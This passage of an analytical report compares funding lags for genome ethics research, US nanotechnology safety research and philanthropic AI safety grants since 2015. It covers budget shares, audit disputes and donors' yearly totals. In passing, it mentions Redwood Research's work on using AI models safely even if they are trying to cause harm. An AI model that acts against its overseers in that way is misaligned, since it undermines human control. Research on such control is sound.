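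By the mid-1990s the programme could have used more money than it got. NIH was funding only 20 to 25% of ELSI applications. If the rejected projects had cost about as much as the funded ones, funding every application would have taken four to five times the money, or roughly 20 to 25% of the genome budget. Many of the rejected applications presumably deserved rejection, so the share that could have been spent usefully was lower. Watson's suggestion that the share might rise to 10% by 1996 looks more realistic than Duster's figure of half. More money might eventually have attracted more researchers, but bioethicists worried that the project was already drawing their field away from more urgent medical questions.

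Watson's range of 3 to 5% began as an answer at a press conference, and there is little sign that anyone calculated the right share. Later funders stayed close to his range. The Netherlands put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and reserved 4%, about €7.6 million, for social and ethical research. By 2004 its national genomics programme was allocating 5%. In Norway, biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes running from 2014 have allocated between 2% and 5%.

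Canada, the European Union and South Korea also set up programmes for this kind of research, although Dolan and colleagues do not report a fixed share of funding for them. In the United States, NHGRI still spends slightly more than the legal minimum. Its 2021 ELSI budget was $23 million, or 5.26% of the money it gave to outside researchers.

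## Nanotechnology and the later money for its safety

The Human Genome Project had an ethics budget from its first years, but the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a later American research programme, began in October 2000 with no money set aside for safety. Its agencies spent $2.9 billion over four years before they started reporting separately how much they spent on studying the technology's risks. The first figure was about 3% of the budget, and it took another five years to approach 5%.

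Nanotechnology means controlling matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials can behave differently at this size. Copper turns transparent, for example, and normally inert gold speeds up chemical reactions. Particles this small can get inside cells, so a substance that is safe in larger pieces may be harmful as a nanomaterial. Safety research mostly examines what the particles do in the body and the environment, and how workers and consumers come into contact with them.

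### From the first advances to a federal programme

Accounts of nanotechnology usually start with three advances. In 1981 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM in Zurich, built the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show individual atoms on a surface. In 1985 Harold Kroto, Robert Curl and Richard Smalley discovered fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In 1991 Sumio Iijima described carbon nanotubes, which are extremely strong and can conduct electricity.

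The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* traces the programme to November 1996, when staff from several agencies began meeting to compare their plans. They had drafted a proposal by August 1999, and President Bill Clinton put it in his budget for fiscal year 2001, which began in October 2000. Congress gave eight agencies a total of $464 million for that year.

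| Advance | Years to the NNI's first budget (October 2000) | Years to the first separate safety figure (fiscal 2005) | Years to a safety share of almost 5% (fiscal 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning tunnelling microscope (1981) | 19 | 23 | 28 |
| Fullerenes (1985) | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Carbon nanotubes (1991) | 9 | 13 | 18 |

The 9 to 19 years in the first column are the wait for a coordinated programme, and they overstate how long researchers waited for money. Federal agencies had been funding nanoscale research for more than a decade by 2000. The NNI's budget is the sum of what each agency decides to spend, so some of the $464 million probably went to work that was already under way.

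For safety research, the first sign of danger may be a fairer starting point than any of the three advances. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, describes a 1995 experiment in which rats died within 30 minutes of exposure to nanosized particles, at a dose considered safe for larger particles. The first separate figure for safety funding came nine years after that experiment. But the researchers had not set out to study nanotechnology, and nobody planned to sell those particles, so funders in 1995 had only a weak reason to act.

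### How much went to safety

The table gives spending in selected years. The totals up to 2006 and for 2010 come from the Congressional Research Service. The director of the NNI's coordination office gave the 2005 safety figure to Physics Today. The figures for 2006 and 2008 come from *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. A second GAO audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012), covers 2010. The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

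| Fiscal year | All NNI spending ($ million) | Safety research ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 2,910 | Not reported separately | |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| 2008 (projected) | About 1,400 | 59 | About 4% |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 90.2 | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimated) | 2,122 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (requested) | 1,449 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

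The share spent on safety began to rise between 2006 and 2008, after growing public pressure. In November 2005, an outside group published an inventory of federal safety research and found less than the government had reported. In early 2006, a German company recalled Magic Nano, a sealant spray for glass and tiles, after users had trouble breathing and some went to hospital. The spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles, but newspapers continued to cite it as a warning about nanotechnology. In July 2006, Maynard, the chief science adviser to the group that published the inventory, called for at least $100 million of closely targeted safety research over two years.

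The order of events is consistent with this pressure having raised the budget, but doesn't prove it. GAO's first audit can't explain the start of the rise, because it came out in March 2008, halfway through the fiscal year with the higher projection. The senators who asked for the audit may have had influence earlier. In their letter, summarised by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, they said they were "extremely concerned" that safety research was getting too little money and that the spending was hard to trace.

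Companies were already selling nanotechnology products by then. Maynard's group had listed about 300 consumer products by mid-2006, roughly a third of which people were meant to swallow or put on their skin. Maynard knew of no well-documented case of a manufactured nanomaterial making anyone ill, but warned that nobody had been looking systematically. The safety money therefore came after the products but before any confirmed harm.

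In 2009 the economic stimulus gave the agencies an extra $511 million for nanotechnology. Safety research received $12 million of it, or 2.3%, about half its share of the regular budget a year later.

The safety share has since fallen. For 2026 the White House asked for 32% less for nanotechnology than in 2025, and 68% less for the category "responsible development", which now includes the safety research. NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety, would get no nanotechnology money, down from $10.5 million in 2024. Congress decides the final amounts, so these figures show the administration's priorities rather than what agencies will spend. A year earlier, the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* had announced a record request of $2.2 billion.

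### The dispute over what counted as safety research

In 2005, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, started the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which produced the inventory that year. The inventory found that the federal government spent about $27 million a year on safety research, compared with the government's own estimate of $39 million (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Research*, 2005).

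Maynard's report the next summer made the gap look much wider. Officials had first put safety spending at about $100 million a year. When critics objected that much of this work had no obvious connection to risk, the officials applied a stricter definition and arrived at $38.5 million, but they didn't publish a list of projects. Among the projects the group could identify, Maynard found $30.6 million for research with some relevance to safety. Only $10.8 million of that, about 1% of the NNI budget, paid for work specifically on the risks of manufactured nanomaterials.

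The National Science Foundation accounted for more than three-quarters of the gap between $38.5 million and $10.8 million. The government credited the agency with $24 million of safety research, and Maynard counted $2.5 million of that as highly relevant.

Maynard's figures have weaknesses too. The group was campaigning for more safety research, some agencies had not given it full information, and its figures covered a slightly different 12 months. The stricter total also left out studies of nanoparticles that people produce by accident, such as those in welding fumes, although these studies could help toxicologists understand manufactured nanoparticles. Clayton Teague, the director of the coordination office, told Physics Today that the agencies had paid for risk research since 2001 and had steadily increased it.

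GAO's auditors were better placed to judge, because they read descriptions of individual projects and discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies. They examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in 2006, and decided that 22 of them had a different main purpose. Removing those projects lowered the total from $37 million to $30.5 million. The government had therefore overstated its spending by about a fifth, far less than Maynard's strictest count implied. GAO's total is almost the same as Maynard's broader one, but this is partly a coincidence, because Maynard had included some work on applications that GAO excluded, and the two counts covered different years.

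Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Some were developing better water filters, and one was developing sensors for toxic gases in workplaces. From 2001 to 2004, the NNI sorted its research into nine "grand challenges", one of which was environmental improvement. In fiscal 2005 it replaced them with seven new categories, none of which covered environmental uses. Agencies had to reclassify their unfinished water filter projects, and the category for environmental, health and safety research seemed the closest match.

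The same rules left out some useful safety research. Scientists who design nanoparticles to carry drugs have to learn whether the particles are toxic and where they build up in the body, but NIH didn't count this work because its main purpose was treatment. The official total also left out 15 safety projects that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no research budget of its own, paid for out of its operating funds between 2004 and 2007.

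In 2008 the government published a new estimate of the NNI's risk research funding for 2006. It was $68 million, nearly twice the amount in the NNI's own budget documents, according to Maynard's *U.S. nanotechnology risk research funding* (2008). *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, 2008) called the government's figures substantially inflated.

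### How a category can create or remove a lag

The funding lag varies widely depending on which of these totals is used. If the lag ends in the first year that safety research received 5% of the NNI budget, the agencies had almost reached that level in 2010 according to the annual budget figures, but had already passed it in 2006 according to the $68 million estimate. If the threshold is 2.5%, the end date is 2005 or earlier according to the budget figures, but GAO's corrected total for 2006 was only 2.3%.

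The four-year gap before the first separate figure for safety spending is also partly due to bookkeeping. If Teague was right that agencies had funded risk research since 2001, the programme and its first safety grants may have started together. If the environmental projects from those years also count as safety research, there was no lag at all. The four years reliably measure only how long the agencies took to track safety spending. That delay still matters because, without a separate figure, Congress couldn't easily tell whether the amount was adequate.

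The rise after 2006 is better supported. When GAO repeated its audit for 2010, it had doubts about 43 of 236 projects, or 18%, the same proportion as before. The remaining projects received $76 million, two and a half times the corrected figure for 2006. Up to $8 million of this was stimulus money, and the second audit covered seven agencies instead of five, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the increase. Because the proportion of doubtful projects stayed about the same, classification errors distort the level of spending much more than the trend.

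The new money also went largely to agencies responsible for health and the environment, as Maynard had recommended. Between 2006 and 2010, spending on projects that GAO accepted as safety research rose from $5.6 million to $26.4 million at NIH, from $3.6 million to $16.9 million at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and from $4.2 million to $9.7 million at NIOSH. The National Science Foundation's spending rose only from $14.7 million to $17.1 million.

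The recent fall is harder to interpret because agencies have changed how they report. FDA officials told GAO that in 2010 they classed all their nanotechnology research as safety research. In 2024 the agency put only $1.7 million of its $12.4 million under responsible development. If it had still counted everything, the safety share that year would have been 2.9% instead of 2.4%. EPA's decline looks more genuine, because its entire nanotechnology budget fell from $17.7 million in 2010 to $4.3 million in 2024.

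A legal minimum would have made classification matter even more, because an agency could have reached it partly by relabelling its water filter research as safety research. In 2008 Representative Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, drafted a bill to reserve at least 10% of the NNI budget for safety research, or about $150 million a year. That year the House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to amend the NNI's founding law, but the Senate didn't act on it, and no minimum became law. Genome ethics was easier to protect with a fixed share, because NIH ran it as a separate programme with its own calls for proposals.

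### Plans, reviews and the choice of projects

Early spending on nanotechnology safety did not closely match the products on sale. Maynard could match $7.9 million of risk research to six common types of nanomaterial, and $6.3 million of it went to carbon. Carbon appeared in 34% of the consumer products made with these materials and silver in 30%, but silver received at most $700,000. There were 24 projects on the lungs and none on the digestive system, although companies were selling nanomaterials in food and supplements. Maynard wondered whether lung toxicologists were more active in the field. If so, the first safety money went mainly to people who already had the right skills, as we would expect given how hard it is for researchers to change subjects.

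The agencies had set up a working group on health and environmental effects in 2003, but it had no power to direct their spending. In September 2006 it listed 75 research needs without ranking them. It cut the list to 25 in August 2007 and published a strategy in February 2008. GAO considered this process reasonable, but the existing projects matched the priorities only loosely. Three of the 25 projects on the environment in 2006 addressed the group's top priority, and 11 addressed its fourth. Only five of the 97 genuine safety projects measured people's exposure to nanomaterials.

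The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was much harsher about the 2008 strategy. It concluded that the document lacked the basic elements of a research strategy, including clear goals and a plan for reaching them. The agencies published a new version in October 2011. Most of the outside researchers, companies and other interested parties who answered a GAO survey rated it somewhat or very effective. But GAO found that the new strategy still had no targets or deadlines for measuring progress and no adequate estimate of what the research would cost. GAO recommended adding them, and the White House science office neither agreed nor disagreed.

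By 2010 the choice of materials had improved, and safety projects most often studied carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide, a common ingredient of sunscreen. But in its 2012 research strategy, the National Research Council reported that scientists still didn't fully understand which properties make a nanomaterial hazardous. Size alone is a poor guide, and for carbon nanotubes, length and purity may matter as well.

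The council's later reviews have covered other subjects. The latest, published in 2025, focused on laboratories, instruments and staff, and recommended that Congress rename the programme the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure.

### The field that warned first

People warned about nanotechnology long before this safety money appeared. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by bonding atoms one by one. He predicted enormous benefits but also warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control, a danger that became known as "grey goo". His proposed technology is now usually called molecular nanotechnology.

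Drexler's ideas helped make nanotechnology famous, but by Muehlhauser's account, the government's NNI largely excluded him and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology. The quarrel with chemists mentioned earlier was partly about money, because some chemists wrongly suspected that the advocates' publicity had brought in a lot of funding. Chemists then worked to keep the advocates out of the field. Philanthropists provided most of the money that kept molecular nanotechnology going.

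Muehlhauser is very uncertain how much this quarrel mattered, and says that doubts about whether assemblers could work might fully explain the field's slow growth. He also dates the NNI to 2003 and attributes it to President George W. Bush, but the Congressional Research Service's history shows that Clinton launched it in 2000 and that Bush signed a law giving it a statutory basis in December 2003. This error affects the argument because the best-known public clash between Drexler and his critics, in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, also took place in December 2003. The agencies had already spent $1.9 billion by then, so the clash can't have caused the exclusion, though it may have reinforced it.

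A simpler explanation is how the government assembled the NNI. Agency staff combined their existing plans, and their agencies mostly supported established sciences with working laboratories. Molecular nanotechnology had few experiments. This fits the study of ten technologies described earlier, in which the same field had money but no early prototypes. A 2006 National Research Council review also treated feasibility as the main problem. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

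The exclusion was less complete than Muehlhauser's account implies, because the NNI left out the idea's best-known advocate but kept a vaguer and more distant version of the idea. Official histories credit the original vision to the physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke in 1959 about building machines at the scale of atoms. A 2004 forecast by Mihail Roco, who led the NNI in its early years, divided nanotechnology into four generations, the last of which was "molecular nanosystems".

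Drexler's 1986 warning came 18 years before the first separate safety budget, but it would have been a poor guide to spending that budget. It concerned self-copying machines that still don't exist, whereas the products that reached the shops contained simple particles, such as silver in socks and titanium dioxide in sunscreen. The most useful early evidence about those particles came from toxicologists studying inhaled dust. A funder who had taken Drexler's warning seriously at the time could easily have paid for years of research on self-copying machines and learned nothing about the particles.

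## Philanthropic funding of AI safety since 2015

Donors who worried about advanced AI in 2015 risked funding research that might prove useless because it concerned the wrong kind of machine, a mistake that a believer in Drexler's warning could also have made. Most of the warnings about AI concerned superintelligent machines, and nobody knew how such machines would work. Some donors still funded the research, and the first large round of private grants for AI safety came in July 2015, almost seven and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

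### The first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young Boston nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk saw how many experts agreed and promised $10 million. According to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, FLI soon issued a call for proposals and planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money on the ones it selected.

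*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and announced about $7 million in awards on 1 July. Most projects were due to start by September. The awards came less than six months after Musk's promise, compared with about ten months from call to award at the National Science Foundation.

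Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's funding for reducing AI risk, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away.

The average award was about $190,000, but the amounts varied widely. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $49,310 from FLI for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. That grant and $8,700 from an Oxford institute paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control.

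Three of the projects tried to teach AI systems what people want by having them observe human behaviour. Others were about AI that explains its decisions, the effects of AI on the economy, and the goals of superintelligent systems. None of the examples in FLI's announcement concerned language models. The grants were proactive funding for advanced AI in general, but they came about three years after the 2012 advance in image recognition that set off the current boom.

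### Open Philanthropy's yearly totals

Open Philanthropy soon became the field's largest donor, but no source reports its technical safety grants for every year using the same definition. The table's figures for 2015 to 2021 come from a genealogy of AI safety published in July 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 count of the funder's public grants. The last two figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

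| Year | Technical safety grants ($ million) | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | Matches the single grant to FLI |
| 2016 | 6.6 | $5.6 million went to one centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | 43.2 | Includes $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2021 | 81.7 | Highest year in the genealogy's series |
| 2022 | 62.1 | Leaves out evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) |
| 2023 | 43.4 | Leaves out evaluations |
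| 2024 | 46 | The funder's own total |
| 2025 | 157 | The funder's own total |

The apparent jump in 2017 comes mostly from one grant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, all of which the genealogy counts in the year of the award. Spreading the grant over its term would lower the 2017 total to $23.2 million, and excluding it would lower the total to $13.2 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated at the time that everyone working on AI safety would together spend about $9 million that year.

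Open Philanthropy expected its grant to OpenAI to do good mainly by giving it influence over OpenAI, rather than by paying for safety research. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy.

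Open Philanthropy guessed in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that between 35% and 90% of its OpenAI grant had supported governance. On that guess, $10.5 million to $27 million of the 2017 "technical" total should be counted as governance funding.

The fall after 2021 is more relevant to funding lags, because the field's largest donor seems to have cut back just as ChatGPT made AI famous. Its technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, dropped by 30% between 2022 and 2023. Peter Favaloro, who worked on these grants, blamed a shortage of staff who could judge technical proposals. He added that colleagues who looked for missed opportunities found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

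In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. In early 2025 it issued a detailed call for technical proposals and simplified its approval process. Its funding for technical safety research more than tripled that year, across more than 200 grants.

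The funding lag from ChatGPT to that call was a little over two years, although a narrower call for tests of language models came earlier. Despite having nearly a decade of experience and plenty of money, the donor took about as long to respond to ChatGPT as the American government took to respond to Shor's quantum algorithm.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the field gained what looked like a second very large donor when Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, by the end of the year. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, presented the fund as a test of different ways to give money away.

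By 1 September, the fund's staff had committed more than $160 million, and outsiders making grants on its behalf had promised another $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). These sums covered many causes and included investments. For AI safety, the genealogy lists $18.7 million in named grants between February and August, a large sum for a new donor in half a year. A broader estimate puts the AI safety total at about $32 million.

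The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes the open letter in which they said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some recipients were still waiting for promised money, while others were trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to.

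OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so AI safety lost its newest large donor just before public interest surged. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, may have made up for part of the loss. Its grants rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, though not all of that was for AI safety.

The collapse seems to have left about half of the promised money unpaid. Commitments to all causes came to $210 million, and the encyclopedia entry records roughly $100 million in grants, although that figure may leave out investments and unpublished grants. The genealogy mistakenly compares a launch pledge of $160 million with payments of $18.7 million. The launch target was at least $100 million, the $160 million is what staff had committed to all causes by September, and the $18.7 million covers only AI safety.

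### Private funding in late 2026

Coefficient Giving responded slowly to ChatGPT, but its spending has since grown greatly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

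Hardly anyone seems to have predicted this. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 trend analysis, used the funder's past giving to project that it would give $105 million in 2025. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

Much of the growth comes from very large grants. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. According to the genealogy, the same funder gave Redwood $25.4 million from 2021 to 2023.

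Decisions have become faster too. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. That is closer to the pace of Fast Grants than to Coefficient Giving's usual pace.

AI safety may not have enough qualified people to use its new funding well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to run them. Part of the new funding is for higher salaries, because AI companies compete for the same researchers. As those companies grow, it costs more to get researchers to switch to AI safety.

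Funding from other donors is growing even faster. In an unofficial tally of funders from mid-2026, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is projected to direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. The tally also includes projections of about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company, and $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. These are rough guesses, and the Longview figure is just double the amount for the first half of the year. If they are about right, Coefficient Giving's share of the money in the tally will fall from roughly 72% to 56%.

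The field may still depend on a few donors more than a list of funders suggests. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. They include Coefficient Giving and CSET, which got most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. Adding up every grant would also count some of this money twice.

### How the genealogy compares money with papers

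The LessWrong genealogy is the broadest attempt to put this history in one dataset. It contains 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Each event has a source and a confidence rating, and is assigned to one of 18 research directions where possible. The dataset lists $763.6 million of itemised grants separately from donors' yearly totals, investments and unfulfilled pledges, to avoid counting the same dollar twice.

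The author used paper counts as an attention proxy, a stand-in for research interest. The papers came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them. Each of 23 directions has its own list of search terms, which the author looked for in titles and abstracts within certain subject categories. A paper can match several directions, so the author also ran one combined search that counts each safety paper once.

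| Year | Safety papers | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | +22% |
| 2023 | 890 | +108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | +146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | +74% |

The number of AI safety papers grew almost elevenfold in four years, and most of the acceleration came after ChatGPT's release. Researchers seem to have responded within a year, while Open Philanthropy's technical grants were falling. The topics examined in the study of scientific prizes also grew without extra NIH support.

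Some of the growth probably reflects a change in vocabulary. Once "AI safety" became a familiar phrase, researchers had more reason to put it in an abstract, including for work they would have described differently in 2021. Labels can also come to cover work with other aims. For example, papers matching the genealogy's search for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then RLHF was a standard way to make commercial chatbots useful, and many of those papers presumably had little to do with preventing harm.

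### Checking the grant figures

The $763.6 million comes from only 79 entries. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 alone, so the dataset must leave out most grants by number. The entries for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are yearly totals that include other causes. About $339 million of the money is from governments, including programme budgets that agencies had announced but not yet spent.

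The omissions undermine the genealogy's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 is more than all the government money in the dataset, from every country and year. Coefficient Giving has also said that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. The estimate comes from an appeal for more donors, but it also suggests that the dataset misses a lot.

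The figures for Open Philanthropy are also inconsistent. Its itemised grants add up to $176.8 million, but its yearly totals add up to $304.5 million. For 2024 the genealogy gives $28 million, apparently from the count of the grants database made that October. Open Philanthropy's own figure is $46 million for technical safety, or $168 million including security and field-building. The genealogy lists one Open Philanthropy grant for evaluations, of $1.5 million, although the October count put 68% of the $28 million, about $19 million, in that category.

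Governance funding has the largest gap. According to the genealogy's figures, it rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, growing 26-fold by 2022 and a further 79% in 2023. The genealogy describes this 46-fold increase as an explosion after ChatGPT, but ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022.

The series also omits grants to CSET, a think tank that advises policymakers on AI and security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019, which the genealogy mentions but leaves out of its yearly figures. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* records another $8 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave a further $38.9 million over three years that August.

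The last column of the table adds this money to the genealogy's series, with the 2019 grant spread evenly over 2019 to 2023 and the August 2021 grant over 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Governance grants in the genealogy ($ million) | Grants to CSET by award date ($ million) | Combined, with CSET's money spread out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | | 0.4 |
| 2019 | No figure | 55.0 | At least 11.0 |
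| 2020 | 1.5 | | 12.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 46.9 | 22.6 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | | 34.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | | 42.4 |

Governance funding still grew a great deal in the combined figures, but the large jump came in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released. Counting grants instead of dollars would hide that jump, because Open Philanthropy's list has only one grant in 2019, to CSET, that was almost entirely for governance, and 14 in 2020.

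### The interpretability result

The genealogy's most striking finding concerns interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It received only $1.04 million in itemised grants, and its attention is about 37 times what that money would predict. The author calculated this by comparing each direction with the average number of papers per dollar:

attention gap = papers on the direction ÷ (grants for the direction × average papers per dollar)

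A gap of 1 means that a direction has as many papers as its funding predicts. The genealogy's search found 1,223 interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025, so the $1.04 million in grants comes to about $850 per paper, which would barely cover a researcher's salary for a week. Other funders must have paid for most of the work, so the result for interpretability can't mean that these grants paid for the research.

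AI companies' spending on their own research, which the dataset doesn't include, is an obvious candidate to explain the gap. Most of the interpretability milestones in the genealogy since 2021 came from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One rough estimate put the cost of safety teams at four AI companies at $32 million in 2023. If a quarter of that went to interpretability, five years at the same rate would total $40 million, enough to close the gap. The one-quarter share is only an illustration, because the companies don't publish a breakdown.

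Counting a single investment as research money would have a similar effect. Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability, raised $50 million, which the genealogy lists separately because investors expect a return. Including it would reduce the gap from 37 to about 0.8, meaning slightly fewer papers than expected from the funding. Goodfire won't have spent all of that on research, but the result clearly depends on whether the investment is counted.

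The dataset also includes interpretability funding under other categories. The genealogy classifies $326 million as field-building, such as fellowships and training, and lists another $83.6 million without a specific direction. FAR.AI and the training programme MATS, both of which Coefficient Giving supports, work on interpretability among other subjects. The National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme, which the genealogy doesn't list under interpretability, also invited proposals on examining the internal logic of models.

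The paper counts are no more reliable, because they depend on the search terms. An initial search for "interpretability" returned many ordinary machine learning papers. Switching to narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", cut the count severalfold. The broader search would have made the gap much larger.

The size of the gap also depends on the other directions, because they help set the average. Adding a large government budget for evaluations lowers average papers per dollar and makes interpretability look more neglected. Governance funding, by contrast, appears high relative to research output partly because policy researchers often publish reports that never appear on arXiv. CSET alone had published more than 120 reports by about 2021.

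The result shows that donors made few grants labelled as interpretability while interest in the field grew quickly. But it is poor evidence that the field was short of money, and the figure of 37 is nearly meaningless.

### What the early grants left behind by 2022

In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that much of its AI giving was meant to build a field that could respond to many possible situations, rather than to support a particular line of research. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the clearest results were organisations and trained people. CSET, for example, grew to more than 50 full-time staff within about three years. Some of the evidence on growing topics described earlier comes from its map of research clusters.

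Other organisations started much smaller. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that eventually became MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The first MATS class had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Classes now have around 100, and MATS reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Most of that growth came after 2022 and needed further grants, so it can't be attributed to the first $250,000 alone.

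Some of the money went directly to people. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $7.5 million for the classes of 2019 to 2022. Redwood Research was also operating by 2022, as was Epoch AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee that collects data on AI progress. When donors had far more to spend in 2025 and 2026, they could give to groups that already had staff and published work. But most of these examples come from Open Philanthropy, which has a reason to remember its successes. Nobody seems to have published a full list of what happened to the early recipients.

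Philanthropy's contribution to the methods in use by 2022 is harder to establish. RLHF grew out of work on learning human preferences that Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. Open Philanthropy had awarded its OpenAI grant only a few months earlier, so the grant is very unlikely to have started that project, though it may have helped with later work. Several of FLI's 2015 grants had funded university research on a similar problem. By 2021 that research had declined as a separate field, partly because companies had found a practical way to train models on human preferences.

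Redwood's methods for controlling untrustworthy models have a clearer link to philanthropy. Donors gave Redwood millions of dollars before it started a formal research programme on the subject in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute now does similar work.

Some organisations that early donors supported have since closed or changed direction. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records almost $2 million for the Oxford institute where philosophers had studied the long-term risks of AI since 2005. The institute closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy also ended its support for the Center for AI Safety with an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, meant to cover about a year of running costs.

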